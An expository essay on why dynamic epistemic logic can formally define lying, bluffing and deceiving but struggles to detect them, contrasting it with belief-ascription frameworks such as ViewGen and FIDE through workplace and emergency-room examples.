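# Why epistemic logics can define deception but struggle to detect it

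## What it takes to define a lie and what it takes to detect one

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Its formulas express what an agent (a person or a computer program) believes about the world and about other agents' beliefs. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) surveys, is a family of logics for how those beliefs change when somebody says or does something. DEL is well suited to studying lies because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and a liar is usually trying to change what the hearer believes.

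A program that holds conversations needs to detect when someone is deceiving it. Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, objected that the logicians could define deception but had no way of detecting it, and that their models were impractical to compute with during a conversation.

### One remark at the water cooler

*Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) gives the example of two colleagues, Jones and Pratt, talking at the office water cooler. Jones says he has heard that Smith is going to become a vice-president. Pratt replies that this is what you get for sucking up to old man Bartleby, whose name is on the firm. Jones believes Smith earned the promotion on merit, but Pratt has implied that it was cronyism. Jones could interpret the words alone in at least six ways.

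| How Jones may take it | What Pratt believes | What Pratt is after | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | It was cronyism; he misread some conversations between Smith and Bartleby | To say what he thinks is true | Offer the evidence of merit |
| Lie | Smith earned it | To make Jones think otherwise, perhaps to set him against Smith | Work out why Pratt wants to manipulate him |
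| Fishing | Nothing either way | To draw out what Jones knows without admitting ignorance | Offer the evidence of merit |
| Bluff | Nothing either way, and he does not care | To look well informed, or to enjoy an argument | Leave it; evidence will not interest him |
| Flattery of the hearer | Makes no difference | To please Jones, whom he takes to be bitter about the promotion | Let Pratt know that he is not bitter |
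| Paltering | Smith earned it, and Smith also flatters Bartleby | To let a true remark suggest a false conclusion | Grant the remark, dispute the conclusion |

Isaac and Bridewell don't spell out responses to flattery or paltering; the responses in the table follow from their descriptions of each. Paltering means misleading someone by saying something one believes to be true. To detect it here, Jones has to separate what Pratt's words literally mean (Smith flattered Bartleby) from what they convey at this point in the conversation (that is why he got the job).

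Whether Pratt is fishing or bluffing, he has no opinion about why Smith got the job. But a bluffer also has an ulterior motive, a goal that he ranks above the conversational norm of saying only what one believes. So Jones needs to know something about Pratt's aims as well as his beliefs before he can choose a response. How much he needs to know depends on his position relative to Pratt. If Pratt is a peer, Jones can ignore the remark once he suspects any ulterior motive. If Pratt is his boss, Jones can still safely ignore a bluff, but a lie may be a hint that Pratt expects more flattery from his own staff, or wants Jones to keep quiet at the next meeting.

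None of this depends on whether Smith really earned the promotion. Jones can reason only from his own beliefs, and if he is wrong about Smith, what he takes for Pratt's honest mistake is true.

### Two different tasks

If we could inspect Pratt's beliefs and aims, we could easily classify his remark by finding the matching row of the table. A definition of lying serves this task, which is to label a statement given the speaker's state of mind.

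Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, classifies announcements by the speaker's belief alone and deliberately sets intentions aside. A speaker who says that p is truthful if she believes p, lying if she believes that p is false, and bluffing if she believes neither. Every speaker with consistent beliefs fits exactly one of these categories. Logicians and philosophers have proposed stricter definitions that add an intention to deceive, but those also take the contents of the speaker's mind as given.

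Jones has to work in the opposite direction. He must infer what Pratt believes and wants from the statement, his own opinion about Smith and whatever he knows about Pratt. Only then can he label the statement. Several states of mind lead to the same sentence, so he cannot tell from the sentence alone which one Pratt is in, and a sharper definition of lying would not help him choose between them.

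Van Ditmarsch points out that telling the truth, lying and bluffing are three different acts to the speaker but look like the same announcement to the hearer. He makes the same point about lies and honest mistakes, which the speaker can tell apart but the hearer cannot, because the hearer may himself be wrong about both the facts and what the speaker thinks of them. The logic can express only that a hearer will attribute a false statement to error if he already believes the speaker is sincere, and will call it a lie if he already believes she is insincere.

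An exception shows what detection by pure logic would require. In a puzzle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each hear a number in private, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Bill has 3, so Anne must have 2 or 4. Anne has 2 and announces that she knows Bill's number. Bill can be certain that she is lying, because she could not work out his number from either 2 or 4. The rules of the game, which both players know and know each other to know, exclude every honest explanation, but office gossip has no such rules.

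Outside games, hearers rely on weaker evidence. According to van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, a listener has to use cues such as the amount of detail, the pitch of the voice and the internal consistency of the story, and estimate how likely this speaker is to lie in this situation. None of these factors appears in a definition of lying, and they are not very good evidence either. In the laboratory studies that van Ditmarsch and colleagues review, amateurs and experts alike detect lies only slightly more often than chance.

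### Beliefs and possible worlds

A small model can help show what the logic does offer a hearer. Logicians write B_a p for "agent a believes that p". Let a be Pratt, the speaker, and b be Jones, the hearer. Let p be the statement that Smith owes his promotion to cronyism, and ¬p its negation, which here means that Smith was promoted on merit. Jones believes Smith was promoted on merit, which is written B_b ¬p.

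Belief operators nest. B_b B_a p means that Jones believes that Pratt believes the cronyism story, in which case Jones takes Pratt to be sincere but wrong. B_b B_a ¬p means that Jones believes that Pratt believes the story is false, in which case Jones takes Pratt for a liar. The flattery reading needs a third layer, B_b B_a B_b p, which means that Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones already suspects cronyism. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and reason from them. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) measures the order of such reasoning by the depth of the nesting, so B_a p is first-order and B_b B_a p is second-order.

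A possible-worlds model, also called a Kripke model, determines whether a formula of this kind is true or false. It consists of a set of worlds (ways things might be), a list of the basic facts that hold in each world, and a set of arrows for each agent. An arrow for Jones from world w to world v means that in w Jones considers v possible. An agent believes a statement in a world if the statement is true in every world the agent's arrows reach from there.

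Before Jones had formed any opinion, he did not know why Smith got the job, but he assumed that Pratt, who hears everything, did. A diagram of this needs only two worlds, drawn as dots side by side. The left dot is labeled Crony, where p is true, and the right dot is labeled Merit, where p is false. Pratt has one arrow at each dot, looping back to that dot. Jones has the same two loops, plus an arrow from each dot to the other.

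We can now read every belief off the drawing. At Crony, Pratt's only arrow leads to a world where p is true, so B_a p holds at Crony. By the same reasoning, B_a ¬p holds at Merit. Jones's arrows lead to both dots from either dot, so he believes neither p nor ¬p. He also doesn't believe that Pratt believes p, because he considers Merit possible, and at Merit Pratt believes ¬p. He does believe that Pratt has an opinion on whether p is true, because Pratt has one at both dots.

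### What an announcement does to the model

The simplest way to add speech to such a model is to delete worlds. Public announcement logic, the most basic part of DEL, covers true announcements that everyone trusts completely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An announcement of p therefore removes all the worlds in which p is false. When Pratt says it was cronyism, the Merit world is removed and Jones is no longer in doubt. This logic cannot represent a lie because it does not allow false announcements.

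Event models make the room. An event model is a second drawing, in which the dots stand for events that may have happened. Each event has a precondition, which must hold in a world for the event to take place there, and the arrows show which events each agent considers possible. In van Ditmarsch's event model for an announcement of p there are three dots:

- a truthful announcement, with the precondition B_a p
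- a lie, with the precondition B_a ¬p
- a bluff, with the precondition that neither B_a p nor B_a ¬p holds.

Pratt's arrows are loops, since he knows which of the three events he is performing. Jones is a trusting hearer in this version, so his arrows all lead to the truthful announcement, whichever event really occurred.

The product update combines the two drawings. It pairs every world with every event and keeps the pairs in which the event's precondition holds at the world. Two worlds and three events give six pairs. Pratt believes p at Crony, so only the truthful announcement can happen there, and he believes ¬p at Merit, so only the lie can happen there. The two pairs that remain, Crony with the truthful announcement and Merit with the lie, are the worlds of the new model. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another if he had an arrow between their worlds and has one between their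 events.

If Pratt's remark is truthful, the real situation is Crony with the truthful announcement. Jones previously considered both worlds possible, but he considers only the truthful event possible. The only surviving pair containing that event is the one at Crony, so his only remaining arrow is the loop at that pair. He therefore believes p and believes that Pratt believes p, and both beliefs are true.

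The other surviving pair is Merit with the lie. Jones's only arrow from there also leads to Crony with the truthful announcement. If Pratt had lied, Jones would have ended up with the same beliefs, but they would have been false. Anyone looking at the whole drawing can see which dot is the lie, but Jones can't, because his beliefs depend only on where his arrows lead.

The Jones of the original story already believes that Smith earned the promotion, so his arrows lead only to Merit. The same update would leave him with no arrows, and an agent without arrows believes every statement, including contradictions. To avoid this, van Ditmarsch adds a version for sceptical hearers, who keep their opinion about the facts when an announcement conflicts with it. Such a hearer considers all three events possible (a truthful announcement, a lie or a bluff). Only what Jones already believed about Pratt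 could narrow these possibilities, because the update can preserve a suspicion but cannot create one.

### The objection of 2011

Bridewell and Isaac wanted a program that can reason about a speaker's mind during a conversation. Their examples come from medicine, where a doctor has to decide how far to trust a patient while the patient is still in the room. They reviewed existing frameworks with that purpose in mind and made two complaints about the logical ones.

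One is about detection. They accepted that recent variants of DEL were strong enough to define deception, but found "as yet no approach to detecting deception within this tradition". The worked example above supports this claim for ordinary conversation, but Anne and Bill's game is an exception. Part of the explanation is that the logicians chose to simplify. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, does not necessarily include the speaker among the agents it models, so it does not need to represent the speaker's intention. That is reasonable for studying what a lie does to its audience, but a detector has to recover the speaker's intention.

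Bridewell and Isaac also considered possible-worlds models impractical for a program that must draw inferences in real time, though they regarded them as a powerful analysis of what information is. Such a model begins with all the possibilities and rules some out as information comes in. A program that lists the worlds one by one needs more than a million of them to represent a hearer who is unsure about twenty independent yes-or-no facts. Bridewell and Isaac gave no proof or timings to support their complaint, so it is best to treat it as a conjecture.

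Epistemic logics could be fast to compute with and still fail to detect lies. Suppose Jones had a program that updated models of any size in a millisecond. He could use it to work out what follows if Pratt is lying and what follows if Pratt is mistaken, but he still would not know which is the case. Conversely, a sound method of detection could run too slowly to use in conversation. Evidence about speed, such as the proof by van de Pol and colleagues that updating beliefs about beliefs in DEL is intractable in general, therefore has no bearing on whether epistemic logics can detect lies.

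Researchers hold four main views on how a hearer like Jones should represent the mind of a speaker like Pratt. Logicians in the DEL tradition would give Jones a possible-worlds model and update it with every utterance. Bridewell and Isaac would have Jones store only the beliefs on which he thinks Pratt differs from him and assume they agree on the rest. Proponents of the probabilistic view would have him weigh how likely Pratt is to hold each belief against what Pratt stands to gain from his statement. Those who train detectors on dialogue would skip the explicit model and let a program learn from past conversations which statements tend to be deceptive.

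## The case for epistemic logic: exact definitions of lying, bluffing and deceiving

The logicians' case starts from the fact that a program cannot look for lies until somebody has specified what counts as one. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, calls formal definitions a key step towards software agents that can cope with others they can't trust. Everyday definitions are not good enough. He quotes a dictionary that defines lying as saying or writing something untrue in order to deceive someone. But an untrue statement isn't always a lie, because the speaker may believe it, as Pratt does if he has misread Smith's conversations with Bartleby.

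Logicians also claim that a definition written in epistemic logic can be used to calculate a lie's effects as well as to classify statements. Given a model of what everybody believes, we can work out how the lie changes those beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.

### Three formulas for lying

Heidenreich collects the conditions that most philosophers accept and uses them to grade the logicians' formulas. His running example is an estate agent showing a customer round a flat. A lie needs four things:

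- a statement, so an agent who merely dresses like an expert has not lied about his experience
- an addressee
- a speaker who believes that the statement is false, whether or not it really is
- an intention that the addressee believe it, which excludes jokes and acting.

A definition of lying must not require the lie to succeed. Suppose the agent praises a floor that he thinks is poor, and the customer is a carpenter who can judge it himself. The carpenter doesn't believe him, but the agent has still lied. Augustine took this view in about AD 395, in a passage that van Ditmarsch and colleagues quote. He held that the liar's fault is the desire to deceive.

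Writing these conditions down requires two operators besides belief. C_ab p means that a says p to b, and I_a p means that a intends to make p true, so I_a B_b p means that a intends b to believe p. Barry O'Neill (2003), Martin Caminada (2009), and Chiaki Sakama, Caminada and Andreas Herzig (2010) each proposed a formula for lying.

| Proposal | Formula for "a lies that p" | Conditions it misses |
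|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p | Intention that b believe p |
| Caminada | C_a p ∧ B_a ¬p | Addressee and intention |
| Sakama, Caminada and Herzig | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p | None |

O'Neill's proposal comes closer than the table suggests. He derives from his rules for communication that the liar intends b to believe that a believes p, which is I_a B_b B_a p. Heidenreich rates it lower because the intended belief is about the speaker's mind rather than the floor. Augustine might have been more lenient, since he concluded that a liar who says something true that he takes to be false still deceives his hearer about what he himself thinks.

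Caminada defines bluffing, which he calls bullshit after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, as C_a p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p, meaning that a says p without believing either p or its negation. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig add a version with an addressee b and the intention I_a B_b p, meaning that a intends b to believe p. A consultant who is paid by the page and pads his report bluffs by Caminada's formula, but he doesn't care whether the client believes the padding, so he doesn't intend to deceive anyone about its content.

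### Why deceiving needs success

"To lie" describes what a speaker does, while "to deceive" describes an effect on somebody else. The estate agent lied to the carpenter but did not deceive him. A definition of deceiving therefore has to include success, which a definition of lying must leave out.

An agent can deceive without making a statement, for example by wearing an expensive suit to persuade a customer that he is experienced when he isn't. But the deceiver must supply evidence that leads the victim to the false conclusion. If the customer believes in the agent's expertise only because a friend vouched for him, the agent hasn't deceived the customer by wearing the suit. As with lying, there must also be an addressee, and the deceiver must believe that p is false and intend to deceive.

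None of the modal-logic definitions that Heidenreich reviewed meets all of these conditions. O'Neill's formula for deceiving is I_a B_b p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ B_b p. It requires intention and success but not evidence, so it also covers the customer who got his false belief from a friend. Georg Meggle's formula requires evidence, but only in the form of a statement, so it excludes the suit. Andrew Jones and Babak Firozabadi's formula lacks only the intention to deceive, and some philosophers think that people can deceive others unintentionally. Some of these failures are therefore disagreements about what the word "deceive" means, and a program's designer could settle them by choosing one meaning.

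Sakama and Caminada took another route and listed the ways of deceiving, following a scheme by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan. The deceiver believes ¬p and either says p or fails to say ¬p. Either course can have four effects on the hearer:

- he starts to believe p
- he goes on believing p
- he stops believing ¬p
- he never comes to believe ¬p.

That makes eight types, each with or without an intention to deceive. If Jones already suspected cronyism and Pratt knew better but let him go on suspecting it, Pratt would be deceiving him by silence. When the silence is intentional, Sakama and Caminada call it withholding information and write it ¬C_ab ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p. This is the same as their formula for a lie, except that silence replaces the statement.

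### Deceiving with the truth

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig also have a formula that covers paltering. Let m be the remark that Smith flatters Bartleby, and let p again be the claim that this got him the job. Pratt deceives Jones with the truth if all of the following hold:

- C_ab m ∧ B_a m: he says m and believes it.
- B_a ¬p: he believes that p is false.
- I_a B_b m ∧ I_a B_b p: he intends Jones to believe both.
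- B_a ¬B_b ¬p: he thinks that Jones doesn't already believe the opposite of p.
- B_a B_b (m ∧ ¬B_b ¬p → p): he thinks that Jones will take m as a reason to conclude p, provided that Jones has no contrary belief.

The last condition is the important one, because it describes the inference that Pratt expects Jones to make. If that expectation is wrong, the plan fails. Here Pratt has misjudged Jones, who believes that Smith earned the promotion and so won't draw the conclusion. Since the formula allows such failures, Heidenreich rejects it as a definition of deceiving. Sakama later presented the same formula as a definition of a half-truth, which suits it better.

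The logicians conclude from this comparison that a liar should depart from his own beliefs as little as possible, because keeping his later statements consistent with the lie limits what he can say. By this reasoning, bluffing is safer than lying, and misleading someone with true statements is safer still. If speakers follow this advice, a program that checks only for statements they disbelieve will miss the deceptions they prefer.

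### A lie as an event

All these formulas describe a single moment. Van Ditmarsch instead treats a lie as an event in the product update, whose only precondition is that the speaker a believes p is false (B_a ¬p).

He considered stricter preconditions, such as requiring that the hearer think the lie possible (¬B_b ¬p). He decided against this because the speaker may not know what the hearer thinks, and we would call her statement a lie either way. He also considered a looser definition of bluffing, as saying p without believing it, which would make every lie a bluff. He kept lying and bluffing separate because, by the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of conversation, saying what you believe to be false is worse than, or at least different from, saying what you merely don't believe.

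The boundary between lying and bluffing is less clear when people talk about their own beliefs. Someone who has no idea whether p is true is bluffing if she says "p", but lying if she says "I believe that p", since she knows she doesn't believe it. The two sentences seem equally dishonest, so van Ditmarsch gives a procedure for rewriting the second in terms of the first, after which both count as bluffs.

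Axioms then state what each announcement does to each person's beliefs. Write [lie_a p] q for "after a lies that p, q is true", and [truth_a p] q for "after a truthfully announces p, q is true". For a trusting hearer b the axiom is

[lie_a p] B_b q ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b [truth_a p] q).

The condition B_a ¬p only means that a is in a position to lie. Where it holds, b believes q after the lie exactly when he already believed that q would be true after a truthful announcement, because he takes the lie for the truth. The speaker knows she is lying, so in the matching axiom she believes q after the lie exactly when she already believed that q would be true after the lie. Van Ditmarsch proves that these axioms are complete. With them, we can translate any formula about the results of announcements into a formula about what people believe beforehand, which is what the logicians mean when they say they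 can show exactly what a lie does.

### One lie, three hearers

The result depends on how the hearer treats news that contradicts what he believes. Van Ditmarsch models three hearers: one believes whatever he hears, even if his beliefs become inconsistent; one rejects what contradicts his current beliefs; and one revises his beliefs to accommodate it.

Suppose Smith earned his promotion, and Pratt knows this but tells Jones it was cronyism. The model has the same two worlds as before, Crony and Merit, and in each Pratt knows why Smith got the job. This time Jones finds Merit more plausible, though he hasn't ruled Crony out, so his arrows from both worlds lead to Merit.

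The trusting Jones keeps only those arrows that lead to worlds where Pratt believes p. He has none, so he ends up believing everything.

The sceptical Jones considers all three kinds of announcement possible. But his arrows lead only to Merit, where Pratt believes ¬p, so the announcement there could only be a lie. Jones keeps his opinion of Smith and correctly concludes that Pratt is lying.

The revising Jones ranks both worlds and events by plausibility. Among events, he ranks truthful announcements as most plausible, then bluffs, then lies. When the two rankings disagree, the ranking of events takes priority. The update leaves two pairs, Crony with a truthful announcement and Merit with a lie. Because a truthful announcement ranks higher than a lie, Jones gives up his earlier belief and accepts the cronyism story. He still considers a lie possible, but less plausible.

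In this model Jones cannot think that Pratt is honestly mistaken, because Pratt is right in both worlds. We can add a third world, Misled, where Smith earned the promotion but Pratt believes the cronyism story, and assume that Jones finds Misled exactly as plausible as Merit. Van Ditmarsch's definitions then give different results for the same lie.

| Hearer | If Jones is certain that Pratt knows the truth | If Jones thinks Pratt may have been misled |
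|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Believes everything, including contradictions | Smith earned it; Pratt is honestly mistaken |
| Sceptical | Smith earned it; Pratt is lying | Smith earned it; Pratt is lying or mistaken |
| Revising | It was cronyism; Pratt is truthful | Smith earned it; Pratt is honestly mistaken |

In the right-hand column, the trusting Jones avoids contradiction because he can keep his arrow to Misled, where Pratt believes p. The revising Jones has two truthful pairs, Crony and Misled, and prefers Misled because he already found it more plausible.

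Pratt is lying in all six cases, but Jones is sure of it in only one. In that case, Jones already believed that Pratt knew Smith had earned the promotion, so he had done the difficult part of detecting the lie before Pratt spoke. Van Ditmarsch deliberately made the revising hearer charitable, because he thinks ranking truthful announcements first and lies last matches how people usually interpret what others say.

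Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove a harsher result for public lies. In their model, the speaker is not one of the modelled agents, and the audience takes whatever he says as the truth. A trusting hearer's beliefs become inconsistent exactly when he already believed the opposite of the announcement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues connect this result with Hannah Arendt's warning that constant political lying destroys people's ability to tell truth from falsehood.

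### Misdirection and misinformation

People can also deceive without words, as in the example of the estate agent's suit. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) extends DEL to cover what people see, with o_b p meaning "b observes that p". Someone can observe something without believing it, as when a person lost in thought at a window sees a car pass but forms no belief about it. What someone observes can also be false, because there are illusions. The only restriction is that nobody observes both p and ¬p at once. The logic has four kinds of action: truthful telling, untruthful telling, truthful showing and untruthful showing.

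Their main example is the French Drop, a magic trick in which the magician pretends to pass a coin from her left hand to her right but keeps it hidden in her left. At the start, the audience considers three worlds possible, with the coin in the left hand, the right hand or neither. The magician then performs an untruthful showing of "right and not left". Afterwards the audience observes the coin in her right hand and believes that it does, while her own observations and beliefs don't change. When she opens her left hand, a truthful showing replaces the audience's false observations with correct ones.

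This provides a way to represent evidence other than statements, which the formulas for lying lack. But the magician in this model always succeeds, given the right starting conditions. Icard and Fervari leave clumsy magicians, whose tricks sometimes fail, for later work. They also define hiding the truth separately from faking a falsehood, and prove that faking ¬p implies hiding p. Their proof covers only spectators who believed and observed ¬p beforehand, and so were already wrong.

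Chow (2020), in *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation*, starts from the hearer. He divides deception into intention, misinformation and trust, and concentrates on misinformation. His hearers notice when a message contradicts what they know, and can then either ignore the message or accept its negation. He proves that these two policies are equivalent in ordinary two-valued logic. In the simplest case, a hearer who finds that p contradicts what he knows is already committed to ¬p, so he learns nothing new by accepting ¬p.

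Chow also judges deception from the receiver's point of view, by asking whether a message conflicts with what the receiver thinks she knows. The drawback is that a true statement can count as deception if the receiver is wrong. For example, a hearer who is sure that whales are fish would classify an accurate biology lesson as misinformation.

### What leaving out intention gains and loses

Van Ditmarsch accepts that liars intend to deceive, but he leaves that intention out. He compares this choice with theories of belief revision, which describe how a person absorbs new information but not why he accepted it. The omission keeps the account simple, because the speaker's beliefs alone determine which kind of announcement she has made, and the complete axioms follow from this.

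The exact definitions miss some distinctions people make in everyday conversation. The logic cannot separate fishing from bluffing, and under it paltering counts as truthful. An estate agent who jokingly names an absurd price counts as a liar. So does a tactful colleague in one of van Ditmarsch's own examples, who says "You may not know that X is having a divorce" to someone who obviously does know.

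Possible-worlds models can represent intentions, so leaving them out was a choice. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest giving each agent a second set of arrows for its preferences, independent of those for its beliefs. Icard and Fervari also assume intention without modelling it, but they point to three later frameworks that do model it, including one by Sakama that combines epistemic logic with causal reasoning. A hearer who used any of these models would have to specify the speaker's preferences as well as her beliefs.

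The models discussed here also have no degrees of confidence. A hearer may find one world more plausible than another, but not twice as plausible. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues ran into this problem with a simplified version of the game Liar's Dice. Player A tosses a coin in secret and announces a result. She wins money if the coin lands heads. Her best strategy is to announce heads whenever it lands heads and to lie in a third of the cases when it lands tails. An opponent who knows this strategy and hears "heads" should put the chance of a lie at one in four. In the logical model the announcement doesn't change his beliefs at all, so they call their analysis "still too crude".

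## The case for storing only the beliefs that differ

The hearer that Bridewell and Isaac proposed builds up his model of the speaker during the conversation, rather than narrowing down a set of possible worlds. He records a difference between the speaker's beliefs and his own whenever he hears a reason to. He stores a short list of these differences, plus whatever he has worked out about the speaker's goals.

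They expected such a list to be small enough for a program to reason with while somebody is talking, though they didn't measure this. The list also holds each belief as a separate item, so a program can check who supplied a belief and move the belief elsewhere if it stops treating that person as reliable.

### Working out a viewpoint on demand

The technique predates its use on liars. Wilks and Bien (1983), in *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, gave a method for computing what one person believes about another from what a program already knows about each of them separately. Wilks and other colleagues developed this into ViewGen, a program that models the beliefs of people in a dialogue. Ballim, Wilks and Barnden (1991), in *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification*, defend it with a thought experiment that asks whether you already know what Mr Gorbachev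 believes the US President believes about Colonel Gaddafi. You can probably work out the answer, but you are unlikely to have already stored it.

ViewGen keeps beliefs in boxes. A box for John inside the program's own box holds what the program believes John believes. The program stores its own beliefs and those on which other people differ from it. It fills in the rest when needed by default ascription, which means assuming that another person shares its view unless there is evidence to the contrary.

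In an example from Ballim and colleagues, a program acts as a medical diagnostician. It believes that John is six feet tall and that he is not healthy, but John believes that he is healthy. To work out John's view of himself, the program tries to copy each of its own beliefs about John into John's box. It copies the height because nothing in the box conflicts with it, but leaves out "John is not healthy" because the box already contains the contrary belief.

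A contrary belief can be any incompatible belief as well as an exact negation, so the program must also treat being sick as incompatible with being healthy, and having green eyes as incompatible with having blue ones. For some beliefs the default is wrong. You may know how many fillings you have, but that is no reason to assume that anyone else does, except perhaps your dentist. Ballim and colleagues treat expertise and secrets in the same way, and ViewGen ascribes such beliefs to people only when there is reason to think they would hold them.

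Secrets also make lies harder to detect. A hearer can copy only his own beliefs into his model of the speaker, so anything the speaker knows that the hearer has never thought of will be missing until he guesses it.

Goals need different treatment from beliefs. My belief that the world is round is a good reason to suppose that you believe it too, but my wanting a car is no reason to suppose that you want one. Lee and Wilks, in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, therefore had ViewGen infer goals from stereotypes (doctors want to cure patients) and from the plans that people seem to be following. When a speaker says that p, the hearer ascribes to the speaker a belief in p and the goal that the hearer believe it. The hearer adopts p only if he has no contrary belief and considers the speaker trustworthy.

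This rule assumes a cooperative speaker, so the program will normally treat a liar's statements as his beliefs. Mark Lee later extended ViewGen to cover deception, but according to Bridewell and Isaac, he mainly wanted to rule deception out so that the program could then look for an implied meaning.

### Separate stores for beliefs, goals and intentions

The 2011 framework keeps ViewGen's nested viewpoints and default ascription. Following Lee, it gives each agent separate stores for its beliefs, its goals (what it wants to be the case) and its intentions (actions that might achieve a goal). Each item has tags recording details such as its source and how firmly the agent holds it.

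Suppose a doctor thinks her patient is sick with a cold, while the patient thinks he has flu. The doctor's belief store contains "sick" and "cold". Her model of the patient stores only "flu" and "not a cold", because it inherits "sick" from her own beliefs.

She also assumes that the patient reasons as she does, so she can apply her own rules of inference inside his model to predict what he will conclude. This assumption doesn't guarantee correct predictions. Alechina and Logan (2010) showed in *Belief ascription under bounded resources* that agents with limited memory and computing power can't be guaranteed to ascribe the right beliefs to one another, even in the long run, though they also proposed a solution for such agents.

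### A Tylenol allergy and a request for Vicodin

Bridewell and Isaac work through a conversation in an emergency department. A patient says he has a terrible headache, and the physician asks whether he has tried a pain reliever such as Tylenol. He replies that he is allergic to Tylenol and that Vicodin really helped last time. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Vicodin contains both acetaminophen and the narcotic hydrocodone, so a patient allergic to Tylenol should not be able to take it.

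The physician begins by believing everything she hears. She believes that the patient has a headache and an allergy and that Vicodin works, and she intends to give him Vicodin. Then she uses what she knows about the ingredients to conclude that he is allergic to Vicodin, which conflicts with her belief that it is an effective treatment for him.

She could resolve this without suspecting anyone, by dropping one of the beliefs or by offering ibuprofen instead. Whether she should suspect him depends on whether he may have an ulterior motive. In the 2011 framework, a speaker may have one if several unrelated goals could explain what he says. The patient may want pain relief, but he may also want to get high, and Tylenol would only help with the pain.

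A possible motive is not enough for an accusation, and a physician who suspected everyone who might want a narcotic would seem paranoid. But the contradiction has already forced her to revise something, and the motive gives her a reason to revise her trust in the patient, not just a belief about drugs.

She then moves every belief that rests on his word from her own store into a model of what he wants her to believe. Let a be the patient, b the physician and h the statement that he has a headache, and write G_a p for "a has the goal that p". She used to believe h, but now she believes only that he wants her to believe h, which is written B_b G_a B_b h. She keeps her goal of treating him, because it comes from her job rather than from anything he said.

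| Stage | What the physician believes | What she thinks he wants her to believe | Her own intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has asked for Vicodin | Headache; allergic to Tylenol; Vicodin works; allergic to Vicodin | Nothing stored yet | Give Vicodin |
| She suspects a lie | Nothing that rests on his word | Headache; allergic to Tylenol; Vicodin works; allergic to Vicodin | None |
| She has thought it through | He is seeking drugs | Headache; allergic to Tylenol; Vicodin works | Recommend rehabilitation |

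She also moves the intention to give Vicodin into the nested model, along with the beliefs. She would give him Vicodin if she believed him, so she can now treat that as what he was trying to bring about and infer that he wants to be intoxicated. In the last row, she has removed the Vicodin allergy from the nested model because she inferred it herself and he never claimed it. Recommending rehabilitation is another way to meet her original goal of treating him.

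If a nurse had warned her that the patient was a known addict, she could have put his statements into the nested model from the start. Van Ditmarsch's hearers are likewise trusting or sceptical before anyone speaks. The 2011 framework adds a reason for a hearer to change from one to the other mid-conversation.

The change is rather crude, because the physician also stops believing that the patient has a headache, though the contradiction concerned two drugs. As Isaac and Bridewell later pointed out, a patient who wants Vicodin for the wrong reasons may still be in severe pain.

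### When the motive is absent or unknown

Bridewell and Isaac then change the drugs. The patient now says he is allergic to Advil but Motrin really helped. Both are brands of ibuprofen, so his claims are inconsistent in the same way. But neither contains a narcotic, and the physician finds no ulterior motive. She can conclude that he has misremembered an allergic reaction or confused the names.

In these two cases, the physician's conclusion depends on which drug the patient requests. A patient who innocently mixes up two brand names will seem confused if he asks for Motrin and like a liar if he asks for Vicodin, even though the physician has learned no more about his honesty in one case than in the other. A better-informed drug seeker could avoid suspicion by claiming to be allergic to Advil and asking for Vicodin, which contains no ibuprofen. His request would not contradict his claim,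 so the physician would have no reason to revise any beliefs. Bridewell and Isaac accept that distinguishing false belief from deception remains difficult.

Their hardest case is fabricated or induced illness, also called Münchausen by proxy, in which a caretaker invents or deliberately causes a child's symptoms and then seeks treatment for them. A mother says her daughter has constant headaches and sinus drainage, has seen three doctors and has had sinus surgery twice. The physician examines the girl and finds nothing wrong. The mother insists that the girl is ill and asks for an x-ray.

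The physician keeps the beliefs that rest on her examination and moves the mother's claims into a nested model. She isn't yet accusing the mother of lying, since the nested model is also a convenient place to keep an account that conflicts with another from a normally reliable source. The physician believes that the girl is healthy, that the mother intends to keep insisting she isn't, and that the mother wants an x-ray. From these beliefs she can conclude, without deciding whether the mother is honest, that the mother wants an unnecessary test.

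The mother's wish for unnecessary tests on her child suggests the diagnosis, which in turn suggests that her earlier statements were deceptive. With the Vicodin patient, the physician suspected deception first, which helped in recognising drug seeking. The mother's motive, however, stays unknown. In 2014, Isaac and Bridewell still listed this among the cases they could not fully characterise, partly because people with the condition don't know their own motive.

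This whole chain depends on the physician being right that the girl is healthy. If the examination missed something, an honest mother who kept asking for an x-ray would fit the same pattern.

### FIDE and the goal of truthfulness

The 2014 version, called the Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities (FIDE), drops the store for intentions and adds an entry for ignorance. If Jones writes ig(p) in Pratt's belief store, he believes Pratt has no opinion about p, and he no longer assumes by default that Pratt shares his opinion.

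FIDE also gives every agent a goal called T, which is to say only what the agent believes. A goal that the agent ranks above T defeats it and is an ulterior motive. A speaker with such a motive is prepared to break T but doesn't have to. The patient who wants Vicodin for recreation has an ulterior motive even if he truthfully reports a severe headache.

When Pratt says something that Jones disbelieves, Jones therefore has to find out whether Pratt has an ulterior motive and what Pratt thinks of his own statement. Isaac and Bridewell set out the combinations in a table, simplified here, in which the speaker has said p and the hearer believes ¬p.

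| What the hearer thinks the speaker believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| p is false | Lying | Misspeaking |
| Neither p nor ¬p | Bluffing | Ignorance |
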